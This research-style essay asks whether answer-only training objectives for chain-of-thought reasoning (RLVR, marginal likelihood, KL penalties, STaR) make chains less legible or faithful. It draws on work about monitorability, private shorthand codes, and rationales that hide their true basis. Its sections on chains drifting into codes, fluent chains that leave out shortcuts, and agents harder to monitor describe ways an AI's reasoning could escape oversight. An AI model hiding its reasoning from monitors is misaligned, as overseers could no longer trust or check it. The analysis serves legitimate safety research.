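# Do objectives that reward only the answer make a model's reasoning less readable and less faithful?

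## Training a model on answers alone: the objectives and the terms

A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the chain can affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically notes that the third side is missing, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

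Models tend to solve hard problems more often when they write a chain of thought, and developers now train them to write chains that help. Much of this training scores only the answer, so a chain earns reward for making the correct answer more probable, regardless of how readable it is. Many people rely on reading these chains to find a model's mistakes or catch it misbehaving. The question is whether the training makes chains harder for people to follow and less faithful to how the model reached its answer.

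### Why the data hold answers and no chains

A typical mathematics dataset pairs each problem with its final answer, called the reference answer. Worked reasoning is much scarcer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) notes that detailed rationales are expensive to write by hand, while questions with bare answers are easy to find. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) gives this scarcity as the reason reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward instead of by imitation, became the usual way to teach reasoning.

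So the model has to supply its own chains of reasoning. The trainer gives it a question, has it write several chains with answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring chains more likely. (STaR, an early method, simply fine-tunes the model on its own chains that end in the right answer.) Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, treat the popular algorithms as variants of this loop and note that it has nothing to reinforce if the model never reaches a correct answer.

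Write x for the question, z for the chain and y for the reference answer. The model first draws a chain from p(z|x), its distribution over chains given the question alone, which statisticians call the prior. Then it draws an answer, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that this answer is the reference answer. The probability of ending up there by any chain at all is the marginal likelihood:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

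The model's probability of giving the reference answer is a sum over every chain it might write. Each term is the probability of writing that chain multiplied by the probability of the reference answer after it. The chain is a latent variable, meaning that it is part of the probabilistic model but is not recorded in the data. Because the sum covers every text the model could produce, trainers estimate it from a few sampled chains instead of computing it exactly.

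### Four objectives

Let s(z) = p(y|x,z) be the probability of the reference answer after the model writes chain z, and let E be the average over the chains the model writes for the question. The marginal likelihood is then E[s(z)]. The table lists four quantities a trainer can maximise. Its last column uses the example of a model that writes two chains equally often, where the first gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1.

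| Objective | Formula | What the trainer needs | Two-chain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | log E[s(z)] | many chains per question | −0.69 |
| Average log-probability | E[log s(z)] | one chain, and the reference answer's probability after it | −1.20 |
| Expected probability | E[s(z)] | the same | 0.5 |
| Correctness reward | E[1 if the sampled answer is right, 0 if not] | one chain, one sampled answer, a checker | 0.5 |

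The second row is a lower bound on the first. The logarithm is concave, so the mean of the logs (−0.11 and −2.30, averaging −1.20) cannot exceed the log of the mean (log 0.5, or −0.69). Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train on this bound because sampled chains give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, but not of the gradient of the log marginal likelihood. The gap of 0.51 measures how far the prior is from the posterior, the distribution over chains given both the question and the answer. The gap is zero when every chain gives the reference answer the same probability; for example, two chains at 0.5 each would score −0.69 on both rows.

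The average log-probability heavily penalises a single chain that nearly rules out the reference answer. A model with chains at 0.5 and 0.5 therefore scores far better than a model with chains at 0.9 and 0.1, even though both are right equally often. Tang and colleagues reduce this penalty by averaging s(z) over several chains before taking the logarithm. With two chains per estimate, the second model's score rises from −1.20 to −0.95, and with more it approaches −0.69.

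Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that the objectives in the last two rows are equal in expectation when only one answer string counts as correct. For a fixed chain z, the model samples an answer and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is y and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the probability of sampling y, which is s(z), and averaging over chains gives E[s(z)]. The correctness reward estimates s(z) from a sampled answer, while the other objective computes it directly. Zhou and colleagues prove that computing it directly never gives a noisier gradient. Training on correctness rewards of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

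A checker's reward can differ from the probability of the stored answer when several strings are acceptable, such as 8/5 and 1.6, an example from Zhou and colleagues. Suppose that after some chain the model writes "8/5" 60% of the time and "1.6" the other 40%. A checker that accepts both gives full reward every time, but the probability of the stored string "8/5" is only 0.6. A chain could therefore gain reward under the expected-probability objective just by making the model more likely to write fractions, without any better reasoning. Davis and Recht observe a related problem with the logarithm, which is a true likelihood only when there is a single correct answer.

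The logarithm also changes which questions matter. Training follows the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the objective fastest, and by elementary calculus

∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x).

The gradient of the probability of a correct answer is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. This factor is 0.01 for a question that the model gets right one time in a hundred, and 0.5 for one it gets right half the time. Relative to the log objective, plain correctness training therefore gives the hard question a fiftieth of the weight it gives the easier one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this identity to show that the correctness reward captures only the first term of a series for the log-likelihood. Its method recovers more of the series, and makes a model up to twenty times as efficient at turning extra attempts into solved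 problems as training with GRPO, a standard algorithm. GRPO's own objective lies between the probability and the log-probability. Davis and Recht show that it is roughly the arcsine of the square root of the probability.

Davis and Recht, by contrast, see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain probability, because a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum under each of them, with all its probability on correct answers. Both positions can hold, since real training stops well short of the optimum, and the weights from the rescaling determine what the model has learned by then.

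When the answer's probability enters the objective, each update has two parts. One makes high-scoring chains more likely, and the other makes the reference answer more likely after the chain the model has just written. The expected-probability objective weights the second part by s(z), so a chain that leads away from the answer contributes little. The average log-probability objective always gives the second part a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chain that miscounts and concludes with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The update still trains the model to write 6 after that chain. They suspect that this teaches a mismatch between reasoning and answer, and they offer this hypothesis as one possible explanation of why earlier methods of this type performed worse than ordinary correctness training.

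The four objectives are all answer-likelihood objectives, in the sense that each depends on a chain only through the probability s(z), or through an answer sampled with that probability. A clear derivation and a string of gibberish receive the same score if the reference answer has probability 0.9 after each.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the one common term that does affect the wording. The trainer keeps a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and subtracts β · KL from the reward, where β is a coefficient and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over texts the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model writes text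 to which the reference model assigns low probability.

Trainers give the divergence penalty a small weight or leave it out. Tang and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they found helped against format collapse and drift from noisy updates. At that setting, a divergence of 100 gives a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of what one correct answer earns under a 0/1 reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the same coefficient for problems with checkable answers but no penalty in their main runs on long-form answers. Zhou and colleagues drop the term, citing reports that removing it makes no significant difference. The penalty protects the reasoning only indirectly. It keeps the chain close to text that the old model would have written, which is usually readable, but it may not penalize a chain that is fluent and misleading.

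### Legibility and faithfulness

"Readable" and "shows how the model got there" are different properties, and a chain can have either without the other.

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 (gibberish, or a language other than the prompt's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The score does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct, so a confused chain that pursues a wrong approach can still score 4 if a person can follow it.

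Faithfulness is how far the chain reflects what determined the answer. A faithful chain need not be a full transcript of the computation. Barez and colleagues ask only that it identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined.

An invented case shows the two coming apart. The question is what 12 pens cost at 2 dollars for every 3 pens, and the prompt adds that a teacher guessed 8 dollars. One model writes:

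> Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs 2 dollars, which gives the total.

It then answers 8. Anyone can follow this. But suppose the model took its number from the teacher, and would have answered 9 after the same sentence had the teacher guessed 9. The chain is legible and unfaithful. A second model writes:

> tricut dozen vier, vier lumen pair, oct shut

It also answers 8. Hardly anyone could follow its chain of thought, which would score 0 or 1 for legibility on Emmons and colleagues' scale. But the chain is still faithful if the model really does divide 12 by 3, hold the result as "vier" and double it, so that replacing "vier" with "fünf" would change the answer to 10.

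Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three properties that one can try to measure. They describe information as flowing from the question through the chain to the answer, with a possible shortcut directly from question to answer. The symbol *a* stands for the answer the model gives, right or wrong.

- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer. Formally, the entropy H(a|z), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the chain, is low.
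- **Completeness:** the question adds nothing further. Once the chain is known, the question carries almost no extra information about the answer, so I(x; a|z) ≈ 0. The shortcut is closed.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

The first pen chain is sufficient for an outside reader, who can multiply four by two. It fails completeness because the teacher's guess changes the answer and the chain never mentions it. It also fails necessity if the model still answers 8 after someone edits "four groups" to "five groups". Testing necessity requires an experiment, because a finished transcript doesn't show what the model would have answered after a different chain.

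Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but this is slightly too strong given their own formulas. Once the chain is known, the question cannot add more information about the answer than the uncertainty that remains, so a chain that fully determines the model's answer is automatically complete. In practice, a chain can be sufficient without being complete because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a second model as the reader. The chain may lead that reader firmly to 8 while the model that wrote it, following the teacher, answers 9.

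Readers can judge legibility from the text, but Emmons and colleagues say that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. The indirect measures used instead are sometimes wrong. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains and the other in 54.3%, but one measure of necessity, based on hiding the chain from the model, ranked the two in the wrong order.

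The objectives do not directly reward any of these properties. The score s(z) is p(y|x,z), which conditions on the question x as well as the chain z, so the model may get the answer y from the chain, the question or both without changing the score.

### Who reads the chains

An objective that ignores wording gives the model no reason either to keep to ordinary language or to abandon it, so it doesn't by itself make chains worse. They would get worse only if a terser or stranger chain raised the answer's probability more than a plain one does, or if a shortcut were more dependable than the reasoning shown. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens, and how strongly.

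The question matters because reading a model's chain of thought is now an ordinary way to check the model. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, Barez and colleagues found that 217 based central claims on the chain as an account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. A language model sorted the papers, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes it as typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing both its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Such a monitor can learn little from illegible text. Legible but unfaithful text is arguably worse, because the monitor has no sign that anything is missing.

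Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list readable language and faithfulness as separate conditions for monitoring, each with its own test. They also collect the leading developers' disclosures. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought reveal the model's conduct, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its chains were still legible. After OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said that chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

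None of this yet shows that answer-only rewards make reasoning less readable or less faithful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects chains to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, and it attributes the trend to several causes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more without a chain, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give them more control over what the chain contains. OpenAI calls its measures of what models can do without a chain and how well they can control it imperfect proxies, and neither measures legibility or faithfulness. A released model reflects all of these influences, so a strange chain in its output is weak evidence about any one of them.

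## What the latent-variable view implies for reading a chain as an explanation

The training objective is only one influence on a released model's chains, but algebra can isolate it by treating the chain as a latent variable, meaning a hidden variable behind the answer. The mathematics supports a weaker reading of the chain as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the chain explains the answer the way an illness explains a patient's symptoms.

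### The gradient identity

Phan and colleagues use a fixed rule to read the answer off the chain. If the chain ends with "The answer is (a)", the rule returns (a). They argue that a good chain should leave no doubt about the answer. With a fixed rule, p(y|x,z) does not depend on the model's parameters, so training can change only which chains the model writes.

Since ∇p = p ∇log p, as before, the marginal likelihood satisfies

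∇log p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) ∇p(z|x) / p(y|x).

By the same fact, ∇p(z|x) = p(z|x) ∇log p(z|x). Substituting that in,

∇log p(y|x) = Σ_z [p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)] ∇log p(z|x).

By Bayes' theorem, the bracket is p(z|x,y), the posterior probability of the chain. So

∇log p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇log p(z|x).

The gradient of the answer's log-probability is the posterior average of the gradient of the chain's log-probability. Training therefore weights each chain in proportion to its prior probability times the probability of the reference answer after it. Phan and colleagues describe this as bootstrapping, since the model learns most from chains that it was already likely to write and after which the right answer is likely. They cannot compute the posterior exactly, so they draw approximate samples from it with the TRICE algorithm.

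The same argument applies to any hidden variable in a model of text, and *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) derives the general version. The argument assumes only that training does not change the answer step, so p(y|x,z) can be any fixed number between 0 and 1. When the answer step is also trained, as it is in most language models, the gradient keeps a term for training the answer, which *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) gives as the posterior average of ∇log p(y|x,z). Through this term, a model can learn to read a new kind of chain, or learn to answer well whatever the chain contains.

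### Four kinds of chain

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model might write four kinds of chain for one question. An honest derivation is common and usually leads to the right answer. A wrong derivation sometimes leads to it by luck. Filler is text that contributes nothing to the answer. Private shorthand is a string that only the model can read. The model almost never writes it, but it always leads to the right answer.

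| Kind of chain | Prior | Answer probability | Product | Posterior | Share after 18 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest derivation | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| Wrong derivation | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| Filler | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Private shorthand | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.526 |

The products add up to 0.519, the marginal likelihood, and dividing each product by 0.519 gives the posterior. Now suppose that each update is exact, meaning it sets the new prior equal to the old posterior, and that the answer probabilities stay fixed.

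Over the first four updates, the wrong derivations and the filler quickly become rare, and the honest derivation rises from 50% of chains to 94%. The shorthand also grows, from 1% to nearly 5%, and from then on the honest derivation is its only serious competitor. Each update multiplies the shorthand's odds against the honest derivation by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Those odds start at 1 to 50, and 1.25 to the 17th power is about 44 and to the 18th about 56, so the shorthand overtakes the honest derivation after 18 updates. Anyone who looked only at the first four updates would wrongly conclude that answer-only training makes reasoning more honest.

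If the honest derivation in the original example also gave the answer with probability 1, every update would multiply the probabilities of both chains by the same factor, and their ratio would stay at 50 to 1. The shorthand ends up more likely in the original example because it is more reliable.

The example probably overstates the danger, because real training takes small gradient steps, which favour whatever is already common. If the model has one adjustable score for each kind of chain, the gradient on that score is the posterior minus the prior, which is +0.271 for the honest derivation and +0.009 for the shorthand. After a small step the shorthand's share falls, because the honest derivation's score rises much more. The shorthand still comes to dominate eventually, but much later than in the example.

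The other exaggeration is the assumption that the honest derivation never improves. Suppose "honest derivation" covers many individual texts, and under a fixed rule four-fifths of them end in the right answer while one-fifth contain a slip. A single exact update would then remove the texts with slips, and the ratio of honest derivations to shorthand would stay at 0.40 to 0.01, or 40 to 1. The shorthand catches up only if honest chains keep failing in ways that training cannot fix.

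### Two things the objective cannot detect

The example assumed that a private shorthand could work as well as plain language. A short proof shows that, as far as the marginal likelihood goes, it always could. Let π be a codebook that pairs every possible text with another text, one to one. Take any model and build a second one that writes π(z) wherever the original would write z, and reads π(z) as the original reads z:

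p′(π(z)|x) = p(z|x) and p′(y|x,π(z)) = p(y|x,z).

The second model's marginal likelihood, Σ_z p′(π(z)|x) p′(y|x,π(z)), equals Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z) because the two sums have the same terms in a different order. The average log-probability, the expected probability and the correctness reward are also the same, because they depend only on how often each value of s(z) occurs. A mild form of this problem occurs in clustering, where an algorithm can find two groups but the data don't determine which one is "group 1".

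The codebook could map each derivation to readable text, such as a recipe or a different, equally fluent derivation. If it used another derivation, a reader would follow every sentence and learn the wrong thing. Relabelling destroys the chain's legibility, or at least the ordinary meaning of its words, but the chain still serves the same function as the original, and anyone with the codebook could recover the reasoning.

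The objective also fails to notice when the chain does no work at all. Suppose the answer does not depend on the chain, so that p(y|x,z) has the same value q for every z. Then

Σ_z p(z|x) q = q Σ_z p(z|x) = q,

since the chain probabilities add up to 1. Every distribution over chains gets the same score. The posterior equals the prior, and the gradient identity gives the chain no push in any direction. Imagine a model that has seen the pen problem so often that it answers 8 with probability 0.9 after any text whatever. A careful derivation, a shopping list and a blank line would all earn 0.9. Here the loss is in faithfulness, and the text may be perfectly readable.

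Both proofs are about ties, and something outside the objective has to break them.

### What favours ordinary language

Pretraining is the most important tie-breaker. The model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human text, so its prior puts nearly all its weight on chains that look like human writing. The relabelling proof also changes how the model writes and reads chains all at once, whereas training moves in small steps. If a model starts writing "vier lumen pair" before it has learned to use such strings, the right answer seldom follows, so the gradient identity gives the string little weight. A code can therefore spread only through intermediate forms that already work. Many such forms exist for terse text, because dropping articles, abbreviating and skipping obvious steps all work immediately. This makes terse text much easier to reach than an arbitrary cipher.

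Shared weights make it somewhat harder for words in a chain to take on new meanings. The same network writes "four" in the chain and reads "four" in the question, so training that changed the word's meaning in one place would tend to disturb it in the other. But shared weights could also make a private code easier to develop, because the writer and reader already have internal representations in common, whereas two separate networks would have to find a code by trial and error.

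The KL penalty directly penalises unusual text, and the four-chain example shows how much. If training maximises the expected probability of the answer minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, a standard result is that the best distribution gives each chain a weight of prior × exp(s(z)/β). The honest derivation and the shorthand get equal weight when exp(0.2/β) = 50, which is at β ≈ 0.051. With a smaller β, the shorthand gets more weight. The coefficient of 0.001 that Tang and colleagues use is about fifty times too small to prevent this here.

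The penalty is much larger when a model writes a whole long chain in code. If each of a hundred words is about 150 times less probable than the plain alternative, the whole text is roughly e^500 times less probable. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.5, more than the 0.2 at stake. So a weak penalty can prevent a model from writing entirely in code but still allow a few odd habits.

Finally, a model can compute only so much without writing. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a calculation with more sequential steps than those layers can perform has to pass through written text. Barez and colleagues report the view that on hard tasks the chain is therefore part of the computation, and the answer depends on it. But they also cite Pfau and colleagues, who found that meaningless filler such as rows of dots let models solve problems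 they had previously failed, especially with close supervision during training. Extra tokens can evidently help through computation that doesn't show in the wording.

Pretraining, shared weights and the KL penalty help keep the wording readable, while limited computation makes hard answers depend on the chain. None of them does much to keep the chain faithful on an easy question, where the model already has the answer and can write fluent text without penalty.

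### Record, argument and hypothesis

People who call a chain an explanation may mean that it is a record of what caused the answer, an argument from which a reader could work out the answer, or a hypothesis that would make sense of the answer if it were true.

An addition problem shows the difference between an argument, a hypothesis and a record. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Some features acted like a lookup table, for example for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others carried out parts of the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That description is a good argument that the answer is 95, and a reasonable hypothesis about how it was reached, since many people who answer 95 use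 that method. As a record of how the model computed the answer, it is wrong, or at best badly incomplete.

The latent-variable framing supports reading a chain as an explanation in the hypothesis sense. The posterior p(z|x,y) weights a chain by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the answer, which are the qualities one would want in a hypothesis. Training moves the model towards writing chains with these qualities before it sees the answer. Such chains are useful, but a good hypothesis can be false, and "plausible" here means only that the model was likely to write the chain.

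The latent-variable view partly supports reading a chain as an explanation in the argument sense. A high s(z) means that the chain is enough for this model to produce the answer when it is also given the question, but that doesn't mean it would be enough for a person. For example, the private shorthand has the highest answer probability of all, but it doesn't work as an argument for anyone other than the model.

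One point in favour of the record sense is that a chain actually exists, whereas most latent variables are statistical devices and some, like the "topic" behind a newspaper article, may not exist at all. The model writes the chain before the answer and conditions the answer on it. This order makes it possible for the chain to influence the answer but doesn't show that it did, because the order is the same when the answer does not depend on the chain. Even a chain that does cause the answer may not reveal why the model wrote that chain and not another.

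Barez and colleagues test whether a chain is a faithful record using criteria close to necessity and completeness. For example, replacing a step with its negation should change the answer. They also include soundness, meaning correct logic, but treat it as less strict, because a faithful record of bad reasoning would contain bad logic. Soundness is a criterion for judging the chain as an argument. Someone looking for a model's mistakes would want a chain that records them faithfully, even though they make it a bad argument.

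Asking people whether an explanation seems good will not settle which sense it satisfies. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures how convincing an explanation is (its plausibility) and cannot measure its faithfulness. They also expect no explanation method to be perfectly faithful, and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs.

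### Networks that selected words and learned a code

An earlier line of research trained explanations with the same structure and ran into the same problem. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a system in which one network selects a few words from a beer review and another predicts the star ratings from those words alone. The selector is given no labels for which words to pick. The training penalises prediction errors, the number of selected words and the number of breaks between them, so the selection is a latent variable that is rewarded for leading to the right answer. Lei and colleagues explicitly assume that a short selection is interpretable.

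The assumption held on their own test, where training on the outcome alone produced sensible, readable selections. For ratings of a beer's appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based network and 38% for a simpler classifier.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, then pointed out that selections that explain nothing can satisfy the same objective. The selector could work out the label itself, then pass on the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The selection would be short and the prediction perfect. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a similar example, in which the selector passes on a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The researchers call this degeneration.

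Yu and colleagues also produced a likely case. They trained a system of Lei and colleagues' type to label short passages about a beer's appearance as positive or negative, with a penalty for selecting more than three pieces of text or more than a fifth of the words. The system tended to select colours. It chose "dark-brown/black color" from a passage that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Yu and colleagues infer that the two networks had divided up the colour words, using some for positive and some for negative. Colour may carry a little real information about a beer, so the inference isn't certain. But accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a network that read the whole passage, as one would expect from a code that fits little beyond the training data. They add that numerical ratings give the selector richer feedback than a yes-or-no label, which may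 be why the earlier system worked so well.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes in several such systems. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For a system of Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41.4% on four-way news topics, where guessing gives 25%. On another dataset it was barely better than chance. When the selector and predictor were trained separately, the film-review figure fell to 54.2%, though separate training did not help on every dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions. Reviewers might put their praise in different places from their complaints.

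Jacovi and Goldberg call such selections Trojan explanations. Their main point is that these selections are faithful by the field's usual definition, because the predictor provably sees only the selected words. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes this as a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds, but the explanation is still useless because a reader expects the words to matter for their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a subtler failure, in which the selector bases its decision on one phrase but passes on a different one that the predictor will reliably interpret the same way. A language model would do much the same if it settled on an answer internally and then wrote a plausible derivation.

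Unlike a selection, an ordinary chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the answer depends only on the text offered as its explanation, because the model can still see the question when it answers. A chain can therefore fail in every way a selection can, and the model can also answer from the question without relying on the chain. Markovian training restores the guarantee by hiding the question.

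The remedies changed the objective or the architecture. Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, and they penalised the selector when this network succeeded. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, and the system now picked out the tan head and the thick lacing. *FR* (2022), short for folded rationalization, makes the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into internal representations. The paper concludes that the predictor can then no longer reliably recover labels from uninformative selections. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports that FR gave the largest improvement of several remedies. These findings partly support the idea that shared weights discourage codes, but FR's analysis covers words selected from the input, and a chain can contain any text.

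### Models trained on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) broke the link between the reasoning and the problem to test whether the reasoning still helped. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the A* search algorithm searching it, and the resulting path. A* always explores the most promising cell next. Each line of its log has a definite meaning, so a program can check whether a model's log is valid, which is impossible with reasoning in English.

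They then made a second dataset by shuffling the logs, so that each maze came with a correct path and the log of some other maze. Finally, they trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on separate mazes. The table shows results on new mazes of the same type as each model's training mazes. Validity is the share of correct paths that came with an entirely valid log.

| Training mazes and logs | Correct paths | Validity | Correct paths after GRPO | Validity after GRPO |
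|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, right logs | 79.9% | 97% | 89.6% | 98% |
| No loops, swapped logs | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like, right logs | 56.2% | 81% | 89.1% | 43% |
| Cave-like, swapped logs | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes without logs found only 10.0% of the paths. Writing a log helped enormously, and a log swapped in from an unrelated maze helped at least as much as the correct one. This is a deliberately constructed case of an ignored chain, because a swapped log carries no information about the correct path, and the answer of a model that has learned the data well should not depend on the log's content. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the logs and not from their meaning. In a smaller experiment, they mixed correct and swapped logs, and accuracy dipped for the mixtures but recovered when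 nearly all the logs were swapped.

The cave-like mazes bear most directly on answer-only rewards. There GRPO raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, while validity fell from 81% to 43%. The share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid log also fell, from about 46% to 39%, so the model lost valid reasoning that it used to have. The drop in validity therefore can't be explained entirely by the model now solving harder mazes, on which its logs had always been poor. No such loss occurred on the loop-free mazes, so correctness training can reduce valid reasoning but doesn't always do so.

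It is hard to say how far this carries over to chains in English. The maze models had no pretraining on human language, so they lacked the strongest force favouring meaningful text. The validity test is also strict, because one illegal step invalidates a log of thousands of tokens. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, though they warn that its unknown training history makes those results harder to interpret.

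In *Position*, several of the same researchers (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) ask the field to stop treating the tokens before an answer as thoughts. They argue that when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the only change is one more token in its context, and nothing like a sudden human insight has occurred. They suggest thinking of the chain as a learned addition to the prompt that raises the probability of a correct solution and need not make sense to anyone. This view defines a chain entirely by what the answer-likelihood objective rewards. Any readability chains have may be an accident of the training data, and the researchers expect it to fade as developers do more reinforcement learning on outcomes.

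They also worry about how chains affect readers. In one study they cite, people shown a model's chain or a summary of it were more likely to accept the answer, even when the answer was wrong. In another, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering chains was more accurate than models trained on tidier ones, but people rated the R1 chains the least interpretable.

Parts of this have decent answers. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that chains need not have an interpretable meaning, not that they never have one. The relabelling proof is consistent with the weaker claim and does not support the stronger one. Calling readability an accident also understates the effect of pretraining. In human writing, the steps of an argument predict its conclusion, so a model that has learned to predict such writing has learned to let the steps influence what comes next. This is a causal reason to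 expect the meaning of the steps to matter, though not a guarantee that it will.

Barez and colleagues, who are skeptical of chains, would still judge faithfulness task by task, because a model may reason in its chain on one problem and write a chain that plays no part in its answer on the next. They also note that an incomplete chain can help a monitor if it contains some sign of bad intent. Kambhampati and colleagues would prefer to have a third party verify the solution. That is clearly better for a maze or a proof, but it helps less when nobody can check the solution, or when the concern is why an agent did something and the finished work would look fine whatever the reason.

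### Predictions

If the latent-variable account is roughly right, it should show up in experiments in several ways.

- Plain wording should survive where it already leads to the answer as reliably as anything else. It should give way where a terser or stranger chain does better, and more so the longer training continues.
- On questions a model can answer unaided, the objective gives it no reason to write anything in particular. Even a slight pressure from elsewhere, such as a charge for length, should then be enough to thin the chain out.
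- A KL penalty should hold off wholesale codes much better than it holds off small abbreviations and odd turns of phrase.
- Chains that a model writes with the correct answer in view should make good hypotheses and poor records. They should fit the answer whether or not the model could have found it alone.
- Legibility and faithfulness should fail separately. A model that takes a shortcut should often produce a clear, fluent chain that leaves the shortcut out.
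- Hiding the question at the moment of answering should make the answer depend on the chain, but it should not stop the chain from turning into a code.

It would count against this account if chains became unreadable in training without making the answer any more probable. The reward could not have selected such chains, so the cause would have to be something else, perhaps noisy updates or the text the model had learned from.

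## STaR and chains written toward a known answer

The self-taught reasoner, or STaR, fine-tunes a model on its own correct chains. When the model gets a question wrong, the trainer shows it the correct answer and asks for a chain that leads there. This step is answer-conditioned generation, and many later pipelines copied it. The latent-variable account predicts that such chains are good hypotheses but poor records of how the model reached the answer.

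### The STaR loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The training loop has five steps.

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write a chain and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt and have the model try again. Keep the new chain if it ends in the marked answer.
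4. Delete the mark, so that the chain looks as if the model had come up with it unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept, and return to step 1 with the result. Stop when accuracy levels off.

One question in the STaR paper asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. In step 3, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model only has to write a justification for it. Without this step, the training loop stops making progress on questions the model always gets wrong.

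On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers, 68.8% after STaR without step 3, and 72.5% after STaR with it. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about thirty times larger, scored 73.0%. On grade-school word problems, step 3 raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and it contributed chains for just 0.5% of the questions.

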